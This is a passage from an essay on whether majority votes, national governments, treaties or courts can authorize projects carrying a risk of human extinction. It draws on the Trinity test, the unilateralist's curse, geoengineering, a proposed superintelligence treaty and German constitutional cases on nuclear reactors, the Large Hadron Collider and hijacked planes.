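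The result of a weighted vote then depends on how the organizers measure a stake. Tännsjö suggests using the largest difference for each person between the possible outcomes. The old man could live for 8 more years or none, and the young woman for 65 or none, so she would have about eight times his voting weight. If instead they measured the change in expected years, he would have 2.8 times hers. Suppose 60% of voters are in his position and 40% in hers, and everyone votes in her own interest:

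| How the organizers measure a stake | Weight of each old voter | Weight of each young voter | Yes total per 100 voters | No total per 100 voters | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Life itself, the same for all | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 | Go ahead |
| Largest difference between outcomes, in years | 8 | 65 | 480 | 2,600 | Stop |
| Change in expected years | 4.2 | 1.5 | 252 | 60 | Go ahead |

The choice of measure could therefore decide the question before anyone voted. Lagerspetz similarly objects that weighted voting in general requires people to agree in advance on which interests count, how much each option would affect them, and how to balance them fairly, when much of politics is about these very questions. Older systems of unequal votes had the same fault. Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes according to the tax they paid, on the theory that taxpayers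 had more at stake.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of social justice, which can give extra weight to those who are worse off. That would at least prevent the rich from buying influence, but Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice too, and should be able to vote on which theory to adopt. Giving everyone an equal vote requires much less prior agreement. The drawback in this case is that someone with three years left to live gets the same say as someone with sixty.

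### Children

The people with the most years to lose are mostly too young to vote. About 30% of the world's people are under 18, which would be 2.4 billion of the 8 billion in the referendum case. All of them get a vote in that hypothetical referendum, including infants who are too young to cast one.

If only the 5.6 billion adults voted and 60% said yes, the project would have 3.36 billion votes, which is only 42% of the people at risk. The other 4.64 billion would be adults who voted no and children who had no vote.

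In a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Axel Gosseries explains that the usual case for excluding children rests on competence. Age is a rough substitute for testing whether someone understands politics well enough to vote. A lower voting age could include sixteen-year-olds, but no sensible age limit would include two-year-olds, who have just as much to lose. Lack of competence may justify denying children the vote, but it doesn't show that their interests matter less.

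One proposal Gosseries mentions would give parents extra votes for their children. If parents used these votes in their children's interests, as guardians should, some would have to vote against their own interests. On the same project, a mother with 40 years left could expect 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 years, so she would gain slightly. Her daughter, with 75 years left, could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72, so she would lose three years. The mother ought to cast one vote for the project and one against. If every child's guardian voted no on the child's behalf, the project would lose by 4.64 billion votes to 3.36 billion.

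A much larger benefit would change this, because a guardian could then reasonably think the gamble was good for the child. Parents can already accept risky surgery for a sick child on these grounds. But the parents' consent does not mean the child agreed, and most people would hesitate to let parents accept a 10% risk of death for a healthy child, even in return for a longer life.

### People who may never exist

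The all-affected principle says that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Political decisions seem to affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle, taken literally, might make every important decision illegitimate. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) observes that democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do, but are still biased towards the short term because future people have no vote.

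Tännsjö avoids this conclusion by denying that political decisions affect people in the distant future. Major policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive under one policy would never have been born under another. If their lives are worth living, they cannot complain that a different policy would have been better for them. The people who would have been born under the other policy do not exist, so it is hard to see how anyone has affected them.

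Extinction is the extreme case, because if the project fails, there will be no later generations to complain, and if it succeeds, later generations will probably be glad it went ahead. On this view, future people have no claim to a vote, even though the loss of humanity's future is a large part of what makes extinction so bad. Tännsjö thinks an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, so he doesn't infer that the future is unimportant. He thinks present voters should try to work out what is morally right rather than only defend their own interests.

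Others would give future people representatives. Lawrence and Reder (2025) draw on the all-affected principle to develop proxy representation for future generations at the international level, and earlier writers proposed reserving seats for them in legislatures. Lagerspetz accepts that such proxies might improve decisions but does not consider this participation, because future people cannot authorize their representatives. A proxy would also have to decide what future people would want, and could easily rely on the techno-utopian assumptions that Cremer and Kemp criticize.

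In another chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius sets these practical problems aside by imagining a guardian angel for every possible future person. Each angel votes only in that person's interests, with a weight proportional to that person's stake. How the angels vote depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

Suppose that it can. If the project stops, one set of people will be born later, and if it goes ahead and succeeds, a different set will be. The angels of the first set will vote no, and those of the second will vote yes. If we extend Arrhenius's rule to chances, and the two sets are equally large with equally good lives, each no vote has a weight of 1 and each yes vote 0.9, because going ahead gives the second set a 90% chance of existing. The project would then lose among the angels, but it would win if it made future lives more than about 11%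 better. It could also win by making future people more numerous, even if their lives were worse. Arrhenius shows that, under his assumptions, this kind of voting ranks populations by their total well-being, and that the angels of a large enough population could outvote everyone alive today.

If existence cannot be better or worse than never existing, the angels of people who would live on only one of the two courses have nothing at stake. Nearly all the angels would then abstain, and people already alive would decide. Possible people therefore get either so much weight that they may overwhelm the living, or almost none. Neither looks much like a shared decision, which supports Tännsjö's view that voters should consider the future but that future people are not missing members of the electorate.

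### A place on the electoral roll

The living refuser abroad has a much more straightforward claim to a vote. But if the organizers give her one, they meet only her first complaint. She may still vote no, lose, and face the same 10% chance of death as before. To claim that she must accept the result, the majority also needs an argument that a fair vote binds those who lose it, such as Christiano's appeal to public equality.

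In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin writes that the all-affected and all-subjected principles "pertain purely to the franchise". In the earlier *Democratically Binding* (2011), he distinguishes who may vote from what they may vote on. He thinks that in an ideal world there could be no limits at all on who may vote, but that there should still be some limits on what they may vote on, set by the logic of democracy itself.

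Angell and Huseby defend the all-affected principle but accept a similar limit. They base the principle on personal autonomy, and say that people should direct their own lives and share in making decisions that have to be collective. Directing one's own life requires some individual rights that are not open to a vote. The all-affected principle does not determine whether these include a right to refuse a 10% risk of death.

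## Whether one nation can authorize a risk to all humanity

There is no world electorate, so a government that wanted democratic approval for a dangerous project would probably ask its own voters or their representatives. The US government asked neither its voters nor Congress before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, although some of its physicists had wondered whether such a blast might ignite the atmosphere. Even an American vote would have given people in other countries no say.

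### What a vote in Congress would have changed

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) traces the worry to the summer of 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create heat unprecedented on Earth. In theory, this could start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later recalled thinking that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to run any chance of this. New calculations soon convinced Teller and his colleagues that it could not happen.

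The report Häggström quotes, which calls for further work, dates from 1946, so it does not show how sure the physicists were on the day of the test. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe remembers the question as settled. Ord is less reassured, because secrecy ruled out outside review and physicists who wanted the bomb for their country had a motive to find it safe. American weapons scientists made a serious mistake in 1954, when the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted. Ord suggests that it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide for everyone else whether the checks were thorough enough.

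Even within the United States, very few people took part in the decision. In *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, Anders (1988) searched government files for presidential approval of the test and found no single order. In December 1944 Franklin Roosevelt approved a progress report that called a full-scale test probably desirable, and the following April Harry Truman raised no objection when officials briefed him. Anders thinks both men saw the test as a minor issue. Most members of Congress knew nothing about it. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorized $800 million for the bomb in 1944 through a clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. In a War Department memo, Patterson (1945) mentions secret sessions in which officials described the project to a House subcommittee only in general terms.

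If Congress had debated the test and voted for it, the decision would not have been left to a few officials, and a committee might have hired its own physicists to check the calculations. But a public debate would have told Japan about the bomb, so members would probably have voted in secret, without consulting the people they represented. About 140 million people lived in the United States, roughly 6% of the world's population, and Congress did not answer to the other 94%. A careful check by the committee's physicists might have made a farmer in Mexico a little safer, but he still would have had no say in the decision.

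### Why a government might decide for its own people

Supporters of national authorization can reply that a national government is usually the largest body that voters can remove. Americans can vote out a president who takes foolish risks, but nobody could vote out a world council. Governments also regularly affect foreigners without asking them. When the US central bank raises interest rates, companies in other countries may go bankrupt, yet few people think those countries should vote on the rates.

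The first point is a good reason to keep governments answerable to their citizens, but it does not show that those citizens can authorize a risk to anyone else. The comparison with interest rates fails because other governments can protect their people from the effects of a rate change, for example by lending to struggling companies, but no government could protect its people from extinction.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, which would be 320 million of the 8 billion in the referendum case. If 60% of them voted yes, that would be 192 million people, or 2.4% of those at risk. American voters cannot waive the claims of the other 96%. They also cannot appeal to equality, as defenders of majority rule do against citizens who refuse the risk, because foreigners had no vote. An argument like Christiano's might therefore show that an American who voted no must accept the result,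 without showing that anyone in Mexico or India must.

Even without a world electorate, there are alternatives to national votes. The philosopher Lawford-Smith, writing about solar geoengineering, argues that large-scale representative sampling could in principle provide global democratic authorization. If researchers asked 10,000 people chosen at random from the whole world and 60% said yes, the true figure would very probably lie between 59% and 61%. Getting honest answers from people who fear their governments would be harder than getting a precise estimate. People outside the sample might also doubt that they had been given an equal say, even if everyone had the same chance of being chosen.

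### Self-defence that endangers bystanders

A government may also claim that it has to act because a rival will build the technology anyway. This was the original reason for the atomic bomb. The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer’s Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn’t the First* describes how the physicists had to weigh the small chance of igniting the atmosphere against their suspicion that Germany was building its own bomb.

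That suspicion had lost its force by the time of the test. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history of Trinity, places the test weeks after the collapse of Nazi Germany, and Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* describes how Japan had replaced Germany as the target. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had helped start Britain's bomb project because he feared a German one, left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the danger. The war with Japan could still support a claim of self-defence, but Japan was nowhere near having a bomb.

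Even a real threat does not justify every defence. Someone under fire in a crowded square may shoot back at her attacker, perhaps even if this slightly endangers bystanders, but she may not throw a bomb that has a 10% chance of killing everyone there. People in neutral countries are like the bystanders, since they have attacked nobody. If the rival threatens conquest, the defending government would be risking their lives for its own country's independence, and Compton thought that even escaping Nazi rule was not worth that risk.

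The defender has a better argument if the rival's project would endanger everyone. Suppose the rival has a probability *q* of completing its project if the defender holds back, and the completed project carries a risk *s* of extinction. Holding back then exposes humanity to a risk of *q* × *s*. If the defender can stop the rival by building first, at a risk *r*, going first makes everyone safer only when *r* is less than *q* × *s*. With a 50% chance that the rival finishes and a 10% risk if it does, the defender's project must carry a risk below 5%. If the defender goes first and the rival builds anyway, with independent risks of 10% each, the chance of extinction rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

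The calculation also depends on why the rival is building. If each side builds only because it expects the other to, both can cite self-defence while together creating the danger they fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), reports that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for joining the race, that it would happen without him. One test of whether a government is sincere in citing self-defence is whether it will promise to stop if the other side does. Ord thinks there was a promising chance of such an agreement in the 1940s, when the physicist Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill distrusted the Soviets and quickly dismissed the idea.

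A nation's defence may also endanger its own citizens. Before the Trinity nuclear test, two scientists forecast a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns, which might need evacuating. The National Security Archive says that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted a monitoring system and an evacuation plan but put secrecy first. Officials were to take no protective measures unless people suffered serious injuries. The bomb was supposedly going to protect the townspeople too, but nobody told them about the danger. A government can ask its citizens to accept some risk for their own defence, but it is not defending them if its project is more likely to kill them than the threat is.

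People abroad can also claim self-defence. If a government builds something with a 10% chance of killing them, they have a stronger case for stopping the government than it has for endangering them, because they threaten nobody. That claim might justify sanctions or sabotage, but it would have to meet the same test as the builder's claim, and an attack that started a nuclear war would probably fail that test.

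### When one yes is enough

National authorization also lets the most willing country decide for all the others. Suppose ten states can each carry out a dangerous project, and each independently approves it with a probability of 0.2. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89%. If one does, people in the other nine face the risk even if their own governments held a fair vote and said no.

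In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study this structure, assuming that everyone involved wants what is best for all. Each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, each agent has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good. With *N* independent agents, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the number of agents grows.

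"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a case in which each of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. If the harm is as large as the typical error in a nation's estimate of the action's value, each nation has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be beneficial. The chance that at least one nation acts is then about 50% with four nations and 97% with twenty.

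Bostrom and colleagues consider deferring to existing laws, which can prevent one reckless laboratory from acting alone. But if each nation has its own law, the problem returns between nations, because the nation that thinks most highly of the project is the most likely to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to act. The table extends the ten-state example to a good project that each state approves with probability 0.8.

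| Rule | Chance that a bad project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one state may act | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.6% | 97% |
| All ten must approve | 0.00001% | 11% |

A majority rule does well at both approving good projects and blocking bad ones. Requiring unanimity blocks nearly all the bad projects but also most of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem "spoiling" and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Some people may still prefer a rule that blocks too much, because a blocked good project can usually go ahead later, while extinction can't be undone.

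Real governments do not judge independently. They read the same scientific reports, which could lead them all to refuse or all to approve, and in a race, one approval can lead to the next. The 89% is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, though a race seems unlikely to make the problem smaller.

Physicists faced a similar problem in March 1939, when Teller, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish papers on the nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but deferred to the other two, who did not. Ord praises this as a way of avoiding the curse. But their decision did not bind Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which published two influential articles that spring despite Szilard's appeal. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and began a nuclear project.

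It is also unclear who should vote, and Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open. They observe that three agents able to carry out a project might favour it while nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Limiting the vote to those able to act may also bias it, since some countries might lack the technology because they thought it a bad idea. But a country that plans to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to vote on what the others do.

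A blog post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without society's approval have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may look that way, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues presumably thought he should not. But people may remember the successes better. History is also a poor guide to risks of this kind because nobody would have survived to record an action that caused human extinction.

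Risks add up across countries even when each electorate decides carefully. If ten countries each approve a different project with an independent 10% risk of extinction, humanity's total risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which no electorate approved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction he would accept for the sake of AI, at 2%. Häggström argues similarly that if every company could run that risk with every new model, a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than survival.

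### Refusing someone else's geoengineering

A national ban on solar geoengineering may achieve little. Mexico banned the practice because a start-up had launched two weather balloons, but the ban cannot keep out the effects of sulphur that others release. Puno (2020), in *A Rights-Based Approach to Governance of Climate Geoengineering*, found that no international agreement governed its deployment. By 2025, Britain had authorized outdoor experiments, Australia had been testing cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef, and start-ups were selling credits for balloons carrying sulphur dioxide (Planetary Security Initiative, 2025). Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, argues that communities around the world deserve inclusive and accountable oversight of the research.

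A small outdoor experiment does not endanger everyone, and a national government may well be able to authorize one. Full deployment is different, and Lawford-Smith asks whether any single actor could have the authority to carry it out. She presents experimental findings from Australia suggesting that a democratic process there would reject deployment. She concludes that deployment by a single actor is impermissible if people elsewhere would reject it too. Her conclusion depends on the assumption that Australians are typical, but people in hotter and poorer countries might see more to gain.

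Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that geoengineering does not always need consent from states and their citizens. In their view, others may override a refusal by those whose emissions have contributed most to climate change. The argument has some force, since a person who sets fire to a street has little ground to object if firefighters damage his property while putting it out.

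But this argument gives no reason to override a farmer in a country with very low emissions who refuses, perhaps because she fears that the rains will fail. Cooling the planet affects both her and the polluters, so a government cannot override the polluters' refusal while respecting hers. Some citizens of high-emitting countries, especially children, have also contributed little to the problem. Pacaol and Tumulak may have shown that some people lose their standing to object, but someone would still need the authority to go ahead.

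Their argument supports the referendum project even less. The people who refuse the project did not cause the diseases it might cure, so they have done nothing to forfeit their objection. The same reasoning applies to companies and governments that are racing to build a dangerous technology. Because they create the danger, their refusal to stop deserves less weight than the objections of the people they endanger.

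### What a treaty can transmit

If one government cannot authorize the project for everyone, perhaps all governments could do so together through a treaty, which would prevent a single state from deciding alone. But each government normally counts as one party, whether it represents Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people or India's 1.4 billion. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so those outside could still object that they were not consulted.

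Counting governments instead of people can reverse the result, even when every country is the same size and holds a fair vote. If six of ten such countries approve the project with 55% in favour, and the other four reject it with 90% against, most governments support it but only 37% of the people do.

An autocrat who signs a treaty without free elections or debate gives his own agreement but not his people's. Requiring every government to agree would not solve this, because a dictator's signature would still not show whether his people had accepted the risk, and a few dictators could block a project that most people wanted. Even a democratic government that signs can convey at most the majority's decision, which does not waive the rights of those who voted no.

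These defects matter less when governments agree to stop a project. A treaty that forbids a deadly risk does not require anyone to waive a right to life, and a ruler without a democratic mandate can promise not to endanger his neighbours, just as anyone can. Such a treaty can still lead to deaths by delaying cures, and the governments that make it must justify that.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of this kind for artificial superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the danger. They say even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so they would presumably reject the referendum project however people voted.

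The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later include other powerful states. The agreement would ban AI training that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10²². Training on that scale needs thousands of expensive chips, so governments could check compliance by tracking them. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

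They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates support the claim that stopping alone achieves little, but they don't show that a country should race, because an agreement would remove the same threat without anyone running the risk.

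Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly but would allow economic sanctions against some that did not. Agreement under such pressure is weak consent. But pressure to stop is easier to defend than pressure to accept a danger, because states may protect their people from a serious threat without the permission of whoever is creating it. It would be harder to defend a later decision by the council that superintelligence had become safe enough to build, because the United States and China would then be accepting a risk on everyone's behalf rather than protecting everyone from one. Together they have a little over a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese government does not face competitive national elections.

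### Calls to ask everyone

Some campaigners want the public to have a say in that later decision. A statement published in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the statement has more than 133,000 signatories and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Rost also says that Anthony Aguirre, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that nobody may develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

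In Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a referendum on AI. He quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion. Harris also says that the heads of the leading AI laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 20% and are willing to take the bet. Sidley's case does not depend on Harris's account of their beliefs. Sidley thinks the public is entitled to a say in how any system that shapes billions of lives is governed, whatever the chance of extinction.

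Sidley concedes that he has no idea what the ballot paper would ask. The 2025 statement's call for "strong public buy-in" is also unclear, since it could mean a majority of Americans, a majority in most countries or a majority of everyone alive. If it meant only Americans, people elsewhere would have no say, as in 1945, whereas a worldwide vote would at least count them.

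## Limits that constitutional and human rights courts set on majorities

No worldwide vote has taken place, but national parliaments have approved dangerous technologies, and people who objected have gone to court. German cases are especially useful because the right to life in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, bars the state from taking life without justification and also requires it to protect people from dangers that others create. Someone who refuses a risk can still invoke this duty to protect life after losing a vote, but judges have limited how much she can demand under it.

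### Parliament's decision on a nuclear reactor

In December 1972, German officials issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked. An appeals court thought plutonium was so dangerous that parliament should have written more specific rules for such reactors, and it referred the question to Germany's constitutional court.

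In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law behind the permit. It held that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear energy, because the choice would deeply affect citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. Parliament had made that choice by passing the Atomic Energy Act, and it did not have to declare separately that it accepted the risks of breeder reactors. Nobody could yet know whether these reactors would prove useful or harmful. The court thought that parliament and the government had to take political responsibility for this uncertainty, and that courts had no legal criteria for replacing their judgement.

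The farmer therefore lost, although he had never agreed to live beside a reactor. But parliament had approved reactors only within limits set by the Act. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still if the consequences would be worse. The judges gave no formula, but a simple one would keep expected deaths constant. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people amounts to 0.01 expected deaths. If that is acceptable, an accident that would kill 8 billion people could have a probability of at most about one in 800 billion. The 10% risk in the referendum case is 80 billion times as high.

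Parliament also had to keep its decision under review, and the constitution might oblige it to decide again if new developments cast doubt on the original choice. The judges gave weight to the fact that Kalkar was only a prototype and that parliament would not decide on large-scale use before the 1990s. Germany finished the reactor in the 1980s but abandoned it in 1991 without running it.

The Act let officials license a reactor even though no engineer can rule out every accident with absolute certainty. Residual risk is the uncertainty left once the state has dealt with every risk that is open to reasonable doubt. In a later case, the same court cited Kalkar for the principle that all citizens must bear this burden, because nobody in a society built on science and technology can escape it. Someone who refuses residual risk cannot veto it. The reason is that it lies beyond the limits of present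 knowledge, not that she or a majority has consented to it, so the reasoning does not cover a known 10% chance of extinction.

### A lawsuit against the end of the world

That later case concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva in which physicists smash protons together at almost the speed of light. It belongs to CERN, a European research organization that then had 20 member states, including Germany. Under some theories, the collisions might create microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zürich feared that one of them could grow until it destroyed the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany to use its influence to keep the experiments at energies that older machines had already reached, at least until someone had disproved the danger by observation.

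Most physicists saw no danger. They expected any such black hole to evaporate immediately, and they had evidence that it would be harmless even if it did not. Cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history without doing harm, and very dense stars such as white dwarfs could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to take up her complaint. The judges said that every public body has a duty to protect life, but that nobody can use this duty to demand that the state exclude all imaginable risks or disprove every warning. Courts normally find a breach only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of what protection requires. But officials who act on uncertain forecasts have a greater responsibility, especially where science is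 entering unknown territory, and must gather as much information as they can.

The judges then set a standard much like the one in Kalkar, under which the greater the possible danger to life, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. Harm of apocalyptic scale must be "practically excluded" by the current state of science and technology.

They also explained that the state must take suitable precautions if there is a comprehensible possibility of such harm that scientists are discussing or that experts at least cannot completely rule out. If the state is itself taking part in the dangerous activity, it must refrain. Purely hypothetical chains of events that raise no reasonable doubt of this kind count only as residual risk. Governments may accept that risk when they support research, because large experiments in basic physics would otherwise be almost impossible, but they must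 first use the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk.

The woman lost because she had not shown that a danger existed, and isolated warnings were not enough to show it. In the translation in the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, and most of their colleagues thought the models had been refuted. She also relied on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

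The judges refused to relax this requirement just because the feared harm was so large. If they had, anyone could have stopped any experiment by predicting a terrible enough result. They contrasted her complaint with the nuclear cases, where everyone agreed that radioactivity was deadly and disputed only whether engineers could control it. A lawsuit in the United States failed on similar grounds. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reports that the judge found no "credible threat of harm", and that the US government did not control the collider.

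The German collider order carries less legal weight than Kalkar. A chamber of three judges issued the order, while a senate of the court, normally eight judges, decided Kalkar. The chamber declined the complaint without fully ruling on its merits, and the woman would have lost even without the sentences on apocalyptic harm. However, the judges said they were applying settled principles and cited Kalkar for them, so a later court would have some reason to follow the order.

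### Applying the test to a risk of several percent

Suppose leading researchers on a technology put the chance that it will cause human extinction at 5% and publish their reasons. That outcome would be hard to call practically excluded, and experts would be discussing it openly, so the German test would require the state to take precautions and forbid it to take part. The test has no exception for projects that most voters support. In the referendum case, where everyone accepts the 10%, Germany would have to stay out even if a large majority of Germans had voted yes.

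A refuser who relied on the order would still need to offer more than a percentage, which does not explain how the harm would come about. The chamber wanted reasoning that others could check independently and that dealt with attempts to refute it. For advanced AI, a complainant would have to explain how developers might lose control of a system and why their safeguards might fail. The government could reply that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements and vary too much to count as established knowledge. The judges would probably let the government weigh the conflicting opinions, as they did with the collider. But the government would then need an assessment that practically excluded extinction, which would be difficult to defend if many of the experts it had consulted disagreed.

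The state's obligations also depend heavily on who builds the technology. If the government ran the project, it would clearly be taking part. If a private company ran it, the state would only have to take suitable precautions, which might mean licences and compulsory safety tests rather than a ban. If the company were in California, German judges could ask their government for little more than diplomacy. The chamber did not decide whether the duty to protect applies when the danger comes from an international organization to which Germany belongs.

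The court also did not consider a dangerous project that would save lives, since nobody expected the collider to cure diseases. Patients who might die without the referendum project could argue that the state has to protect them too. But German courts usually let the state choose how to fulfil this duty, so patients would find it hard to insist on one particular cure, especially one that endangered everyone else. They would have a better argument if stopping the project also carried a risk of extinction, because then neither choice would meet the test.

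### How a judge could weigh the evidence

Any court that adopted the German test would have to decide which doubts are reasonable, often without understanding the science. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, uses the collider to show how several of the usual methods of American law fail in this situation. He expects similar cases to arise from other technologies and mentions artificially intelligent machines as one possibility.

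American judges can stop a dangerous activity even when a disaster is unlikely. In a 1946 case, a railway company sued a coal company that was removing pillars from its mine, which might have sent part of a mountain sliding onto the line. The first court thought a landslide was too unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals judges agreed that the odds were against it but reversed the decision, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

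Taken literally, that principle would forbid the railway too. Some American courts therefore consider whether the person seeking a temporary ban has raised serious questions and whether refusing the ban would cause much more hardship than granting it. The end of the world is plainly worse than delaying a project for a few years and leaving thousands of physicists without work, so the case depends on whether the questions are serious. The hearing may take place only ten days after the defendant learns of the request.

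Expert witnesses may not settle the matter, because physicists who testify tend to have a personal stake, fearing for either their jobs or their lives. Courts can exclude unreliable experts by asking whether their theories are testable and generally accepted by other scientists. But only the destruction of the Earth could confirm the theory that the collider was dangerous. General acceptance is also poor evidence when the complaint is that a scientific community has misjudged the risk of its own experiment.

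Cost-benefit analysis does no better with tiny probabilities. The judge Richard Posner estimated that an earlier American collider would bring benefits of $2.1 billion and cost $1.7 billion. He put the risk of extinction at one in 10 million a year for ten years, or one in a million overall, and the loss at $500 trillion. That gives an expected loss of $500 million, which leaves the collider with a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raises the benefits to $3 billion and lowers the loss from extinction to about $180 trillion, figures he considers equally reasonable, and gets a net gain of $1.1 billion. With a 10% risk, Posner's figure would give an expected loss of $50 trillion, so small changes like these would matter less. A project that cured most diseases might still be worth more than that, and the answer would again depend on how the judge valued human lives.

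Johnson proposes that judges in such cases examine how people arrived at their assurance of safety. Judges can ask how new the theory is, where mistakes might have entered the work, whether scientists have been discouraged from disagreeing, and who stands to gain. Investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster, for example, blamed NASA's organizational culture as much as the piece of foam that damaged the shuttle. Johnson opposes turning such cases away, because that would put scientists' decisions about everyone's safety beyond the reach of law, and he opposes banning whatever judges cannot understand, because frivolous objectors could then halt any sufficiently complicated research.

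When Johnson applied this method to the collider, he found that the argument for its safety had changed twice in less than ten years. In 1999 physicists thought that no accelerator would be powerful enough to make a black hole in the foreseeable future. New theories then suggested that the collider might make them, so physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate. After a respected physicist questioned the theory of evaporation, they turned to the evidence from white dwarf stars. Johnson concluded that the collider's critics deserved a serious hearing, but he did not conclude that it was dangerous.

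Under his approach, a court would examine experts more closely than the German chamber did when it let the government rely on the prevailing scientific view. That seems better suited to advanced AI, because many of the people who know most about the risk work for companies that hope to profit from the technology, and no theory of how such systems will behave has held up long enough to deserve much trust.

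### Passengers on a hijacked plane

German judges have given parliament much less freedom when the state itself would do the killing. In January 2003, less than two years after the 11 September attacks, an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into a skyscraper. He was confused and acting alone, and he eventually landed. Parliament then passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Six frequent flyers challenged the law.

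The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the power to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. One reason was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency. The judges also held that parliament could not authorize the killing of innocent passengers and crew, even to save people on the ground. Although the Basic Law lets parliament restrict the right to life by statute, it forbids the state to treat people as mere objects, and the judges thought that killing some people as a means of saving others would do that.

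Supporters of the law had used arguments much like those for imposing an existential risk. They argued that anybody who boards a plane consents to being shot down if hijackers turn it into a weapon. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction", and implied consent to a risk of extinction is no more plausible. Supporters also argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges replied that the constitution protects a life equally however long it is likely to last, which also counts against Decker's defence of AI risk, since he relies on the fact that everyone now alive will die eventually. The judges also held that the state's duty to protect people on the ground did not justify the law, because the state may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

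The passengers had a stronger complaint than the refusers in one respect, because their killing would have been deliberate, as in the survival lottery. The judgment therefore does not prevent parliament from licensing reactors and other activities that may kill by accident. But like the passengers, the refusers did nothing to create the danger and cannot escape it. The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, partly because attackers can save themselves by giving up their plan.

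The judges left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if that were the only way to save the whole community from an attack meant to destroy it. If such a duty exists, it might extend to the risky deflection of an asteroid, but hardly to the referendum project.

### What two climate rulings left to voters

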